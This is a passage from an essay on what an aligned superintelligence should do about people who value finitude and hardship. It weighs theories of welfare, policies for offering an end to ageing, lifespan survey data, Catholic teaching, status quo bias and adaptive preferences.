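# What an aligned superintelligence should do if people value finitude and hardship

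## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person at almost every intellectual task. Researchers call an AI aligned when it reliably aims at what is good for people, or at what they want. An aligned superintelligence might stop people ageing, cure most diseases, and produce so much that nobody had to work for a living. Many people would welcome this. Others say that a life needs an end, or that things are worth having partly because they are hard to get, and for them the disappearance of death, difficulty and want would be a loss. What should the AI do about these people, and about everyone who lives alongside them?

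Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) divides the alignment problem into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow some set of values, and a normative part, which values to give it. The question about death and difficulty is normative, and it would remain even if engineers finished the technical work. People in the industry have begun to raise it publicly. In November 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, talked about "death becoming a choice" (TechSpot, *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice*, 2026).

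### One person, and what she might be refusing

Ines, an invented example, is 61, teaches music, is healthy and likes her life. She swims in the sea through the winter and is slowly learning a set of cello suites that may be too hard for her. When friends ask her about death, she says that it gives life its shape. She says she had her children when she did, changed jobs at fifty and made peace with her brother last year because she knew her time was limited. A superintelligence could end her ageing tomorrow with a safe treatment, but she has not asked for it.

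Philosophers have worked out versions of her view. John Danaher, writing for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, attributes to Samuel Scheffler the view that our idea of a life, and of success in it, depends on life having stages that come to an end. John Fischer lists several related ideas, including that an endless life would lack form and could not make a story.

Ending ageing, however, would not make Ines unable to die. Fischer borrows Stephen Cave's distinction between "medical immortality" and "true immortality", or more plainly, *ageless life* and *indestructible life*. Someone with an ageless life never dies of disease or bodily decay, but can still die in a fall or by choice. Someone with an indestructible life cannot die, even by choice, and knows it. Fischer complains that many arguments against living forever assume an indestructible life, although the best-known example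 in the debate involves only an ageless one.

Max More, in *Transhumanism does not require immortality*, distinguishes between not ageing, never having to die, and being unable to die even if one wants to. He agrees that the last is a nightmare and thinks people oppose research on ageing partly because they have it in mind. He also retells the Greek myth of Tithonus, whose lover, the goddess Eos, asked Zeus to make him immortal but forgot to ask for youth. Tithonus kept ageing and did not die, which is almost the opposite of what Ines could have.

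The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) estimates how long people would live if they did not age. Healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries die at a rate of about 0.05 to 0.08 per cent a year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. If the rate stayed at 0.07 per cent, people could expect 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400, more years. (Fischer cites an expert's guess of six thousand years, which implies a yearly risk of about one in 6,000.) At Bostrom's rate, about 7 per cent of people would die in any given century, and half would be dead within a thousand years. But no part of life would count as late, because the risk would never rise and someone aged 900 could expect as many more years as someone aged 20.

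Ines's remark could mean several things. She may value the fact that life ends, and an ageless life would still end. She may value its ending at a roughly known time, which agelessness would take away. Or she may care about growing old itself, with its changes of body and role, and Scheffler's talk of stages seems closest to this. An AI that heard "death gives life its shape" and took her off the list for treatment might have misunderstood her.

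### Hardship and scarcity

Hardship covers effort, difficulty, pain and loss. Ines chose the cold water and the cello suites, but not the slipped disc that kept her in bed for a winter. Much of life falls somewhere in between. She chose to have children but hardly chose the year without sleep, and she took her first teaching job because the rent was due. An AI that respected chosen hardships and removed imposed ones would still have to decide what to do about the ones in between.

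Removing a hardship also differs from removing the need to undergo it. A road to the top of a mountain removes the need to climb but leaves the climb there for anyone who wants it, whereas flattening the mountain removes the climb too. An AI that played the suites for Ines whenever she wished to hear them would be building a road, while one that gave her the skill overnight would be flattening the mountain. Removing every such need would lead to what Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, calls a "post-instrumental" condition, where human effort serves no practical purpose.

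Scarcity means having less of something than people want, so that they must work, choose or compete for it. A lack of food, shelter or medicine differs from a lack of sea views both in what it does to people and in how far an AI could end it. Better farms can feed everyone, but more production can't give everyone the only house on a headland. Someone who says that scarcity makes things precious may well be thinking of things like the house rather than food.

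### What "aligned" leaves open

What an aligned AI should do for Ines depends on what it is aligned with. Gabriel separates six possibilities: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and moral values. In Ines's case, the main choice is between what she says she wants, what she would say she wants on reflection, and what is good for her, whether or not she would ever agree.

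The simplest course is to follow what Ines says. However, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that preferences may be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Her remark is certainly underspecified. She could be misinformed, if she pictures Tithonus when someone mentions long life. Her preference could also be adaptive, meaning that she formed it by adjusting to limited options. She may have accepted death because nobody ever offered her an alternative. None of this shows that she is wrong. Her behaviour cannot resolve the doubt either because, as Gabriel points out, behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face, and she has never faced this one.

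An AI could instead try to work out what Ines would want with better information and clearer thinking. Someone would then have to design the filter that the AI applies to what it observes. Even a perfectly informed Ines might still want to grow old, since Gabriel, following David Hume, notes that full information and sound reasoning are compatible with any aim. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) treats preferences differently, as things people construct from their values, norms and reasons. On this account, the AI should use her refusal as evidence of what she cares about (her children, her brother, finishing things) rather than as the target.

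The remaining possibility is that the AI aims directly at Ines's good. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want more of this. They argue that alignment research has concentrated on preventing harm, and that a system can become safer without becoming better at helping people flourish. They also recognise the danger of paternalism, which is acting against or without a person's wishes for that person's own good. They would therefore leave individuals and communities in charge of the goals a system pursues for them. Ines could authorise an AI to hold her to her long-term aims, but the AI could not choose those aims for her.

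### Three theories of welfare

An AI that aims at Ines's good needs some account of what her good is. Philosophers use "welfare" or "well-being" for how well a life goes for the person who lives it, rather than how moral or admirable the life is. Since Derek Parfit's work in the 1980s, they have usually sorted theories of welfare into three families.

*Hedonism* is the view that welfare consists of pleasure and the absence of suffering. In Jeremy Bentham's version, a pleasure's value depends on its intensity and duration, so extra years of even mild enjoyment always add to welfare. In a thought experiment from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, a soul waiting to be born can have either eighty years of rich human life or the life of an oyster that feels faint pleasure for as long as the soul likes. Bentham's view uncomfortably implies that the soul should choose the oyster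 if its life would be long enough. Some hedonists accept this, but John Stuart Mill held that certain pleasures are better in kind, so no amount of lower pleasure makes up for them. An AI guided only by hedonism would end Ines's ageing if it expected the added years to bring her more pleasure than suffering, including any distress at the treatment itself.

*Desire theory* is the view that welfare consists of getting what one wants. Robert Nozick's experience machine supports it. This imaginary device would give its user any experience at all, for life, without the user knowing it was an illusion. Someone who wants to write a great novel would not get that from the machine. The theory must also specify which desires count. If only present desires count, a furious boy who wants to shoot himself to spite his mother would be better off doing it. If the theory adds up satisfied desires over a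 lifetime, it implies that people would be better off taking up Parfit's imaginary drug. The drug gives no pleasure and causes a strong craving every morning, but the supply is free and endless, so the user would satisfy thousands of desires. Some desire theorists therefore give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, and Ines's is one of these. Others count *idealised* desires, those a person would have if better informed and thinking more clearly. An AI guided by desire theory would let Ines age for as long as she wants that for her life as a whole, or, on the idealised version, for as long as she would want it if she understood the alternative.

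*Objective-list theory* holds that some things, such as achievement, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Its defenders disagree about what belongs on the list and why; perfectionists, for example, include whatever develops human nature. Critics call the theory élitist. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit people only when they also want or enjoy them. Another is to add autonomy, the running of one's own life, to the list. An AI guided by an objective list would end Ines's ageing if it expected a longer life to give her more of the listed goods, unless the treatment took away too much of another, such as autonomy.

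The three families do not cover every theory of welfare. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* cites Wayne Sumner's, which identifies welfare with satisfaction with one's life, as long as that satisfaction does not rest on fundamental errors. By that measure Ines is already doing well, unless her contentment depends on a serious mistake. No theory of welfare has direct moral implications by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person could hold a very demanding view of what is good for people and still forbid anyone to impose it on them.

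### Four policies

What the AI may do is therefore a further matter, and it has four broad options. The table applies them to ageing.

| Policy | What the AI does | If Ines says nothing | If she refuses | If she asks for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory removal | Ends ageing in everyone | She stops ageing | She stops ageing | She stops ageing |
| Removal by default with a right to exit | Treats everyone except those who decline, and reverses the treatment for anyone who wants that | She stops ageing | She ages | She stops ageing |
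| Offer on request | Tells people the treatment exists and gives it to those who ask | She ages | She ages | She stops ageing |
| No removal | Gives the treatment to nobody | She ages | She ages | She ages |

Compulsory removal overrides people who refuse, while no removal overrides people who ask. The default and the offer both respect the wishes of these groups. They differ only over people who say nothing, and there could be a great many of them. An AI need not adopt one policy for everything. It might wipe out malaria without asking, offer to end ageing, and leave cello practice alone. Some combinations are impossible, though, such as an indestructible life with a right to end it by dying.

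An AI that could end ageing tomorrow and does not has made a choice, so no removal is a policy for it, as it would not be for an agent that was unable to help. Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other misfortunes. He uses the figure to argue that forgoing superintelligence is not a risk-free baseline, and holding back is not risk-free for an AI that already exists either. The figure proves less than it may seem to, because it includes people who would have refused treatment as well as people who would have begged for it, and many moral views judge letting someone die less harshly than killing. Still, whoever designs the AI to hold back needs reasons for that, just as they would for having it act. Making an offer also changes Ines's situation, even if she declines, because her ageing then becomes something she has decided on.

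### The order of the decisions

Choosing among the policies takes several decisions, and the later ones depend on the earlier. A designer first has to find out what people want, from surveys and from public statements such as the papal encyclical on AI. Then someone must decide whether to count the wishes people voice or corrected ones, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal of *coherent extrapolated volition*, under which an AI would do what humanity would agree in wanting if people knew more and thought better. The next questions are whether an endless life would be good for the person living it and whether an easy one would. Answering the second requires evidence about how people fare when they no longer face hardship and want. The designer needs those answers before asking when the AI may override a refusal like Ines's. Other people also have a stake, including children, who cannot yet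 choose for themselves, and those who want everyone to stay mortal. The last decisions are what terms any offer should have and how to check that the AI keeps to them.

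## What people say about long life, sadness and limits

Pollsters have asked many people how long they would like to live, but far fewer how much sadness or difficulty they would keep if they could design their own lives. In *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) asked about both lifespan and sadness to test a common assumption in economics, that people who can choose freely take as much of a good thing as they can get.

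### A perfect life with some sadness in it

For their first study, the researchers recruited 2,392 people online in Australia, Chile, China, Hong Kong, India, Japan, Peru, Russia and the United States. They asked everyone twice, "If you could choose how long you lived, how long would that be?" Participants answered once assuming that they would age at the normal rate and once imagining a "magic pill of eternal youth". Both times they could write a number of years or the word "forever". For happiness, they picked a point on a scale from 0 (only sadness) to 100 (only happiness and "no sadness ever"). They used similar scales for health, pleasure, freedom and self-esteem.

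With normal ageing, the median answer was 90 years, a little more than people in these places can already expect. With an imaginary pill that kept them young, it was 120, and 29.3 per cent wrote "forever". Most people therefore chose a limited lifespan even when they could stay young. They were moderate about other things too, with average answers on the scales mostly between 70 and 80. More than a third of participants wanted perfect health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness with no sadness at all.

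Hornsey's team did not ask people why they would accept some sadness when so many wanted perfect health. One possible explanation is that people lose nothing by being perfectly healthy, whereas someone who could never feel sad could not grieve for a friend. The wording may also have mattered, since "no sadness ever" sounds more drastic than "completely healthy". In either case, people were not asking for any particular cause of sadness. Someone who wants to be able to grieve still wants the friend to live, so an AI that left diseases uncured to preserve sadness would have badly misread the answers.

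The second study covered 27 countries and had similar results. The abstract gives a total of 6,239 participants, but the main analysis uses the 5,650 who lived in the right country and passed an attention check. The researchers had expected more modest ideals in what they call holistic cultures, where the main influence has been Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. They reasoned that people there tend to think good and bad experiences depend on each other and keep giving way to each other. In both studies, people in these cultures chose a median lifespan of 100 years with the pill, compared with 150 elsewhere, and their ideals for happiness, health and the rest were about six points lower.

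A habit of avoiding the ends of a scale doesn't explain this well. People chose their own numbers for lifespan, and Indonesia and the Philippines, two Asian countries outside these traditions, had some of the highest ideals. Still, the researchers did not measure holistic thinking itself, so something else about the countries may be responsible.

Figures for single countries are less reliable. Peru's median with the pill was 150 years in the first study and 500 in the second, while China's fell from 199.5 to 120. No country had more than a few hundred participants, and a median is unstable when some people answer 85 and others "forever". In India the median was 100 both times, so at most half of the participants there wanted more than a century of youth. Yet India had the highest share of people who wanted to live forever in the Oxford Longevity Project's *The Global Longevity Survey 2024*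 (2024), which covered 14,000 adults in 25 countries that April and May. The share was 54.9 per cent in India and 16.4 per cent in Japan. Such numbers are too unreliable to justify giving an AI different policies for different nations.

### How the wording changes the answer

Ninety was also the median answer in the United States when Pew Research Center asked 8,750 adults in September 2025 until what age they would want to live if they had a choice (*On average, Americans want to live until they're 91*, 2025). The median was the same in spring 2013, when 2,012 adults took part in the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond*. In 2025, 16 per cent named an age below 80, 29 per cent wanted to reach at least 100 and 7 per cent at least 120. The 2025 question did not mention health, and people could not answer "forever" because the form accepted no number above 200.

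Verasight's *More Americans pick 90 or older as the right age to die* (2026) reports another American poll, which asked 1,000 adults in May 2026 for the ideal age to die. The highest option was "90 or older", and 44.6 per cent chose it, but this answer doesn't separate people who hoped for 91 from people who hoped never to die.

Polls that allow the answer "forever" give very different results. The writer David Ewing Duncan asked audiences at his talks on biotechnology, according to the philosopher Ingemar Patrick Linden in *A Philosopher's Case Against Death*. Donner, Fortney and colleagues promised people a young mind in a young body in *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (2016). Barnett and Helphrey offered 593 young adults and 318 older ones an imaginary pill in *Who wants to live forever?* (2021). The polling firm YouGov questioned Britons in 2018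 for a museum exhibition, and again in 2021 for the study of attitudes to death behind its *Will it be possible to live forever?*. It also ran an American poll in about 2018, reported in *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*, an article on an advocacy site.

| Survey | What people could choose | Share choosing "forever" |
|---|---|---|
| Duncan, by 2012: about 30,000 people at US talks | 80, 120 or 150 years, or forever, allowing for medical breakthroughs | Under 1% |
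| YouGov, 2018: Britain | Various ages, or forever, with ageing halted and good health guaranteed | 17% |
| YouGov, about 2018: 1,200 Americans | A normal lifespan, a longer one, or forever, with no promise of health | 19% |
| Hornsey and colleagues, 2018: first study | Any number of years, or forever, with eternal youth | 29% |
| Barnett and Helphrey, 2021: 911 Americans | Yes, no or unsure, to a pill for living forever at one's current age | 33% |
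| Oxford Longevity Project, 2024: 25 countries | Whether or not they wanted to live forever | 37% |
| YouGov, 2021: Britain | Whether or not to live forever, at the bodily age they liked best and with their minds intact | 41% |
| Donner and colleagues, 2016: 1,000 Americans | 85, 120 or 150 years, or indefinitely, with mind and body staying young | 42% |

In the two British polls, people were offered much the same thing, but the share wanting to live forever rose from 17 per cent in 2018 to 41 per cent in 2021. Opinion may have shifted, but the options had also changed. In 2018 people could choose a long life that wasn't endless, and 24 per cent wanted to pass 100 without living forever. In 2021 they could only say yes or no to living forever, even if they wanted 300 healthy years. The change in options can't be the whole explanation, since Donner and colleagues also offered intermediate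 ages and found the highest share of all wanting to live forever. Some people don't seem to have settled views. In the 2026 survey *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation*, respondents could tick as many options as they liked. Slightly more ticked living indefinitely (25.7 per cent) than an extra hundred youthful years (23.7 per cent), although anyone who lived indefinitely in good health would get the hundred years too.

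"Forever" can also mean either a life without ageing or a life that cannot end. *If Death Were Optional, Would You Still Choose It?* reports an informal YouGov poll in which people could say they would live on, healthy and young, if they were free to end their lives when they wished. Most were open to a long life and wanted the option to end it. The sample was not representative, but the result suggests that some people who reject "forever" do so because they don't want to be trapped.

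The prospect of frailty explains much of people's reluctance to live very long, but far from all of it. Donner and colleagues asked the same people about several kinds of long life. If only the mind or only the body stayed young, 65.3 per cent wanted to stop at 85, the lowest age on offer. If both stayed young, 79.7 per cent wanted at least 120 years. The researchers conclude that people who reject long life mostly imagine a long period of frailty. Their repeat of the survey, with 1,500 people, gives weaker support, since 74.4 per cent wanted at least 120 years with guaranteed health and 57.4 per cent wanted this without it. In a 2018 YouGov poll, 40 per cent of the Britons told to assume they would stay healthy still did not want to live past 100.

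Barnett and Helphrey's pill would have kept people at their current age, so an 88-year-old who took it would have stayed 88. Futurism, a news site, reported that overall 42 per cent refused it and 25 per cent were unsure, and that older people said they would rather be kept at an age decades younger than their own.

Recent polls often make people choose between a healthy life and a long one. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026), published in National Geographic in August, reports a survey of 1,000 US adults that the magazine commissioned. Sixty-four per cent would accept a shorter life if it spared them physical and mental decline. The Korea Daily's *Healthy Lifespan* (2026) reported a similar figure, 72 per cent, in November. These are sensible answers to a trade-off that people face in medicine today but that a superintelligence might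 remove. Much of the reluctance disappears when the trade-off does. In the National Geographic survey, 61 per cent would pause their biological age at a particular year if they could, which would make them more or less ageless. However, only 9 per cent regarded ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat. An AI would therefore get quite different answers from the same people depending on whether it offered to pause their age or to treat their ageing.

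Company also affects whether people want a longer life. In an undated YouGov poll, only 18 per cent would consider living forever if it meant losing all human contact. *Aging-related fears and their associations with ideal life expectancy* (2021) found that people wanted especially short lives if they feared loneliness or illness in old age and did not much fear death. Few polls specify whether family and friends would also get the treatment, though for someone like Ines, living for centuries with her brother and children is a different offer from outliving them by centuries.

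People also answer differently for themselves and for others. In 2013 Pew Research Center asked Americans about treatments that would slow ageing and let people live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent did not want them and 38 per cent did, but 68 per cent thought that most people would want them, which does not match what people said for themselves. They may have misjudged others, or they may have refused because it seemed the respectable answer and been franker about others than about themselves. Donner and colleagues wonder whether people expect others to age in better health. Pew also found that 51 per cent thought the treatments would be bad for society, yet 79 per cent said that everyone who wanted them should be able to get them. Many people who would refuse the treatments themselves, and who thought them bad for society, did not want to stop anyone else from having them.

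*Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* describes an unpublished survey in which 198 Britons compared imaginary worlds. Sixty-nine per cent preferred a world of 2 million people living to 100 over one of 64 million living to 75. The preference for fewer, longer lives faded once lifespans passed about 150 years, and at 200 years people split almost evenly.

### The reasons people give

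Some people refuse life-extending treatments for reasons that a superintelligence could address. In 2013 two-thirds of Americans expected medical scientists to offer the treatments before fully understanding their effects on health, and the same share expected only the wealthy to get them. In 2026, 72 per cent worried about the risks of new longevity technologies. In July 2026 the Russian polling organisation FOM reported in *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* ("Increasing Life Expectancy") that 68 per cent of Russians either saw no advantage in living to 120 or 150 or gave no answer. The dangers they named most often were overpopulation and frailty, each mentioned by only about one person in eight. A safe, free treatment that kept people well would remove several of these worries, and people who had refused only because of them might then accept it.

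Other objections to life-extending treatments would remain even if the treatments were safe and affordable, because they are objections to interfering with nature. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 58 per cent of Americans agreed that such treatments would be "fundamentally unnatural". About a third said life-prolonging medical advances are generally bad because they interfere with the natural cycle of life. Only a fifth of that group would want to use such treatments to live to 120, compared with about half of those who thought medical advances were good.

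Many people say they have accepted death. Linden, who thinks death is plainly awful, kept meeting this attitude among his students and friends, and at first he assumed they were pretending. Many were agnostics who did not expect heaven and said they had made peace with dying. He collects justifications from philosophy and everyday life, including that a limit makes choices matter, that life has stages like the seasons, and that the old should make room for the young. Ines's remark about the shape of life is a similar justification. It is hard to say how many people share her view, because the informal YouGov poll asked twice whether death gives life meaning, and the answers changed with the wording. Most people rejected the idea in one version of the question, and more accepted it in the other.

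One person can hold several of these views at once. In September 2026, a reader wrote in the discussion at Scientific American's *How long should humans live?* (2026) that impermanence makes life beautiful, as it does a flower. The same reader worried about boredom and outliving loved ones, but still wanted to live forever because of a lingering fear of hell, and preferred living forever to living for thousands of years and then dying. A poll asking whether people want to live forever would record a yes from this reader but not these doubts.

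People also weigh a longer life against the things they enjoy in it. In National Geographic's survey, a third of people would give up alcohol for ten more healthy years, but only 15 per cent would give up their favourite food, 16 per cent would retire later and 9 per cent would leave their partner. Nearly a fifth would give up nothing, though they might still accept the ten years if no sacrifice were required. These answers suggest that most people want more time for the life they already have, and that an AI would serve them badly if it lengthened their lives by taking away what they value in them.

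### Two Catholic statements on limits

*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), a papal encyclical (formal teaching letter) about AI, makes the fullest recent case for accepting limits. In paragraph 118, the pope complains that people now see incapacity, illness, old age and suffering mainly as defects to correct. He writes that "humanity flourishes not despite limitations, but often through them".

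Leo argues that people learn compassion and generosity, and sometimes a new wisdom, when they meet rejection, illness or the loss of someone they love. People who love cannot avoid suffering, he says, so eliminating suffering entirely would also eliminate love and desire. People can recognise the dignity of others who are vulnerable because they know what it is to be vulnerable and to fail. He also warns that if people come to see human beings as something to perfect or surpass, they will find it easier to treat some lives as less useful or less worthy. He thinks it right to relieve suffering, and he welcomes technology that does so, as long as people keep the capacity for relationship and love.

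The argument about love is good against removing every possibility of loss, but much weaker against ending ageing, because people who didn't age could still quarrel, part, fail at things and die in accidents. The argument about growth is right that people become kinder through illness, but nobody would infect people to improve their character, and some who learned from an illness would have given up the lesson to be well. Leo lists old age beside illness and offers no rule for deciding which limits to relieve and which to accept.

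A defender could answer that Leo is criticising an attitude, not supplying a rule. On that reading, the encyclical is more about how an AI offers treatments than which ones it offers. The AI could end Ines's ageing if she asked, without treating her grey hair as a fault or her neighbour's refusal as a symptom. On alignment itself, Leo argues that making AI more moral is not enough if a few people decide what its morality is, and he wants open discussion of the ethics built into it. That objection would apply equally to a designer who built in the pope's own view of limits and gave nobody a choice.

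Two months earlier, in March 2026, the International Theological Commission, a body of Catholic theologians, had published *Quo vadis, humanitas?*, from which Leo borrows a sentence on human greatness and limitation. The commission describes four ways of responding to finitude. People can treat it as absolute, escape from it into a fictitious infinity, try to come to terms with it, or live in the tension between the finite and the infinite while hoping for fulfilment as a gift. The commission favours the last. It accuses transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and even death, of a naive and arrogant quest for "immanent immortality", meaning endless life within this world. But it also warns against resigning oneself to every limit, because that would mean forgetting what human intelligence can do.

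Both texts look forward to a life after death. Leo writes of entering an inexhaustible life through God's grace, and the commission looks forward to "the fullness of risen life". A Catholic who turned down an ageless life for these reasons would do so because she expects something better after death, not because she wants to stop existing. An AI that recorded her as wanting her life to end would have her wish nearly backwards. Linden's agnostic friends might refuse the same treatment without expecting anything after death, so proof that there is no afterlife would remove her reason for refusing but not theirs.

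Polls give conflicting evidence on how much such beliefs matter. Freethink's *Who wants to live forever?* describes a 2017 study that found a strong link between belief in an afterlife and reluctance to extend one's life. In Britain in 2021, though, religious and non-religious people were about equally willing to live forever, and 52 per cent of all Britons said they would like another life after they die. According to the Faraday Institute's *Science & Religion* (2022), the 2013 American survey found that views on life extension were only weakly connected with belief in God or churchgoing, and differed little by belief in life after death. Catholics in that survey also disagreed among themselves, so an AI could not work out what a particular Catholic wants by reading an encyclical. Among Hispanic Catholics, 44 per cent thought much longer lives would be good for society, compared with 31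 per cent of white Catholics.

### What an AI could do with the answers

The polls are good evidence against imposing the same choice on everyone. In the 2024 survey, 37.4 per cent of people wanted to live forever, the same share did not, and 25.2 per cent were undecided. If people felt the same way about ending ageing, making treatment compulsory would override the wishes of more than a third of humanity, and withholding it from everyone would override those of as many others. The undecided quarter would matter most in choosing between treating people by default and offering treatment on request.

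Few people in the polls reject longer life in every form. Even with a young mind and body guaranteed, about a fifth of Donner's respondents wanted to stop at 85, which is still longer than the average American lives. In the American poll from about 2018, which promised nothing about health, 23 per cent wanted no more than a normal lifespan, while 61 per cent wanted a longer or endless one. Many people do reject particular versions of longer life, such as one that is frail, lonely, unfair or impossible to leave. A designer who read "56 per cent would refuse" as a vote against removing limits on lifespan would be ignoring most of what people have said since.

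But the people in these surveys were all answering hypothetical questions, and most had hardly considered the matter. In 2013 more than half of Americans had never heard of treatments that might extend life by decades, and those who had heard at least a little were more favourable towards them. Status quo bias may also have led people to prefer the lifespans they already know, and patients facing real treatment decisions sometimes choose differently from how they had predicted.

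Another problem with asking people for a number is that it makes them settle in advance something an ageless person could decide a year at a time. At 61, Ines might well write "90" on a form and mean it. If she had stopped ageing and was still swimming at 89, an AI that treated the form as an instruction would let her die the following year, when it could have asked her again.

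## Which wishes should count: stated, corrected or idealised

Asking Ines again at 89 would give the AI a more recent answer, but she might only be repeating a mistake. People often misjudge what they want, and a wish to die at about the usual age looks suspicious because it so closely matches what people can expect anyway. The designer has to decide whether the AI should follow the wishes people state, those wishes with particular errors corrected, or the wishes a much wiser version of each person would have.

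### Why about eighty?

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the current state of affairs. In one of its examples, researchers asked California electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Some customers already had a much more reliable supply than others. Of these, 60.2 per cent chose the service they had, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose the service they had, and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. Unless the two groups had opposite tastes, many people were choosing what they were used to.

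Bostrom and Ord test for this bias by asking someone who thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity whether it would be good to reduce it. Someone who rejects both changes needs to explain why the present amount is best. A quantity like lifespan can take many values, and only a few of them can be better than all nearby values, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

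Suppose Ines thinks it would be bad for people to live to 150. She presumably wouldn't want them to die at 50 either, since she changed careers at that age and is glad she did. She then needs a reason why about 80 is better than either. It isn't enough to say that a life needs an end, because a life of 150 years has one. It also isn't enough to say that a limit makes choices matter, because a limit of 50 years should then make them matter even more.

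The US President's Council on Bioethics came close to testing its own view in this way. In *Beyond Therapy*, it suggested that a very long life, with its end out of sight, might be worth less, and wondered whether people had already extended their lives too far. The council then said that it would not favour shortening them. Bostrom and Ord complain that it stopped there, without explaining why both longer and shorter lives would be worse.

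They accept that people can sometimes give such an explanation. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to alter their clothes, buildings and vehicles, so it makes sense to leave height alone. Longer lives would also disrupt pensions, careers and inheritance. But the disruption would happen once, while the benefits would continue, and a superintelligence could probably compensate for most of it. Risk is another possible reason for leaving things alone, though a weaker one if people can stop the treatment. Evolution gives us a better reason to leave the size of the heart alone than to leave lifespan alone, because it favours traits that help people reproduce, whether or not they make life go well.

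A more promising reply is that about 80 years fits the stages of a human life. People take some twenty years to grow up, then work and perhaps raise children, then see their grandchildren and slow down. Someone who dies at 50 misses the later stages, and someone who lives to 150 might spend seventy years with no stage left to enter, so 80 could be better than both. But this assumes that the stages stay the same length. If people aged at half the present speed, 150 years would hold the same stages as 80 do now. The reply therefore counts against a very long old age, and perhaps against an ageless life, in which the last stages never come, but not against a longer life as such. Ines could consistently refuse to stop ageing and accept an offer to age more slowly.

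Bostrom and Ord also concede in a footnote that the test is less decisive about very large changes, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to have a best point inside it. Someone who can't explain why 80 is better than 90 might still be right that 200 is better than 1,400. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof.

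Bostrom and Ord have a second version for people who answer the first by pointing to costs or risks. Applied to lifespan, it starts with a pollutant that is about to shorten everyone's healthy life. Scientists can offset the damage by permanently slowing ageing, and almost everyone would want them to. Years later the pollutant begins to disappear, so people will live longer than ever unless they act. Should they take up heavy smoking to bring their lifespans back down? If not, they are content with the same result that slowing ageing would have produced in a world without the pollutant, and Bostrom and Ord think this is a strong reason to accept the treatment in that world too. But the example is persuasive partly because it uses smoking. If people could return to the old lifespan by stopping a daily pill, some might, perhaps including Ines.

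Even people who fail both tests may have a reason to refuse. In an experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar, and about 90 per cent kept what they had when offered a swap. The students may have become attached to their gifts, which Bostrom and Ord accept need not be irrational. They designed their tests for judgements about which outcome is better, although they think people can also use them on decisions about their own lives. The AI can point out that Ines's argument is weak if she says that nobody should live past 80, but it has no error to correct if she says that she is fond of the kind of life she has.

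### Sour grapes

However, people can grow fond of something only because the alternatives are out of reach. Jon Elster named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. In Elster's account, adaptive preferences form without people noticing, unlike the preferences of someone who deliberately trains herself to want only what she can have. One sign that a preference is adaptive is that it goes away when the options improve. For example, if the fox would eat the grapes once it could reach them, this suggests that it never really objected to the taste.

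Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to much more serious cases. In *Women and Human Development* (2000) she describes Indian women who put up with violence or poor food partly because they saw this as a woman's lot. She did not think their acceptance made these conditions good enough, and she proposed judging people's lives by a list of things everyone should be able to do and be. The first item on the list is being able to live to the end of a human life "of normal length". By that standard, Ines loses nothing by dying at 85 today. But if most people stopped ageing, the normal length of a life would change, and the same death might count as a deprivation.

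Serene Khader's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011) defines adaptive preferences more narrowly, as those that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, that formed under conditions bad for flourishing, and that the person would probably give up after thinking about them under better conditions. It is hard to say whether Ines's preference fits. She is flourishing now, but she might not be at 88, and nobody has lived under the better conditions. Khader also warns outsiders against assuming that people with adaptive preferences can't think for themselves, and recommends working with them to decide what would be better. Her account would give the AI a reason to talk to Ines, but not to ignore her.

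Advocates of longer life often make the same point with a joke. *Arguing Once More Against "Death Gives Life Meaning"*, from Fight Aging!, quotes a version in which everyone is hit on the head with a baseball bat once a week. Philosophers soon find many advantages in this, such as becoming tougher and enjoying the other days more, but people who had never been hit would not ask to be.

The joke reminds us that people can find reasons for almost anything they can't avoid. Some of these reasons may still be good, and people can check them one at a time. Someone who says that the bat makes other days sweeter may be right, but the benefit is plainly too small to justify the pain. Ines says that a limited life led her to have children when she did and to make peace with her brother, and these are not small benefits. The AI would have to consider whether she could have had them without the limit.

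People who lived on would adapt as well. If Ines takes the treatment, she might be horrified at 200 that she nearly settled for 85. But by then she has had more than a century to get used to living past 85, and all her plans depend on staying alive. If she refuses the treatment, she might be content at 85 to be near the end. If adaptation discredits that contentment, it also discredits her horror at 200. Elster also described the opposite of sour grapes, when people want something more because they can't have it, and some of the longing for endless life may be of that kind.

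Philosophers have found this hard to resolve even for ordinary decisions. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers someone who will prefer to be single if she marries and to be married if she stays single. Her preferences can't settle which life is better for her, because they change with the choice. Ines, by contrast, might be glad either way, so her later approval wouldn't help the AI choose between the two policies. It would be an even worse guide if the AI could influence what she came to think.

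### Wishes that change when the moment comes

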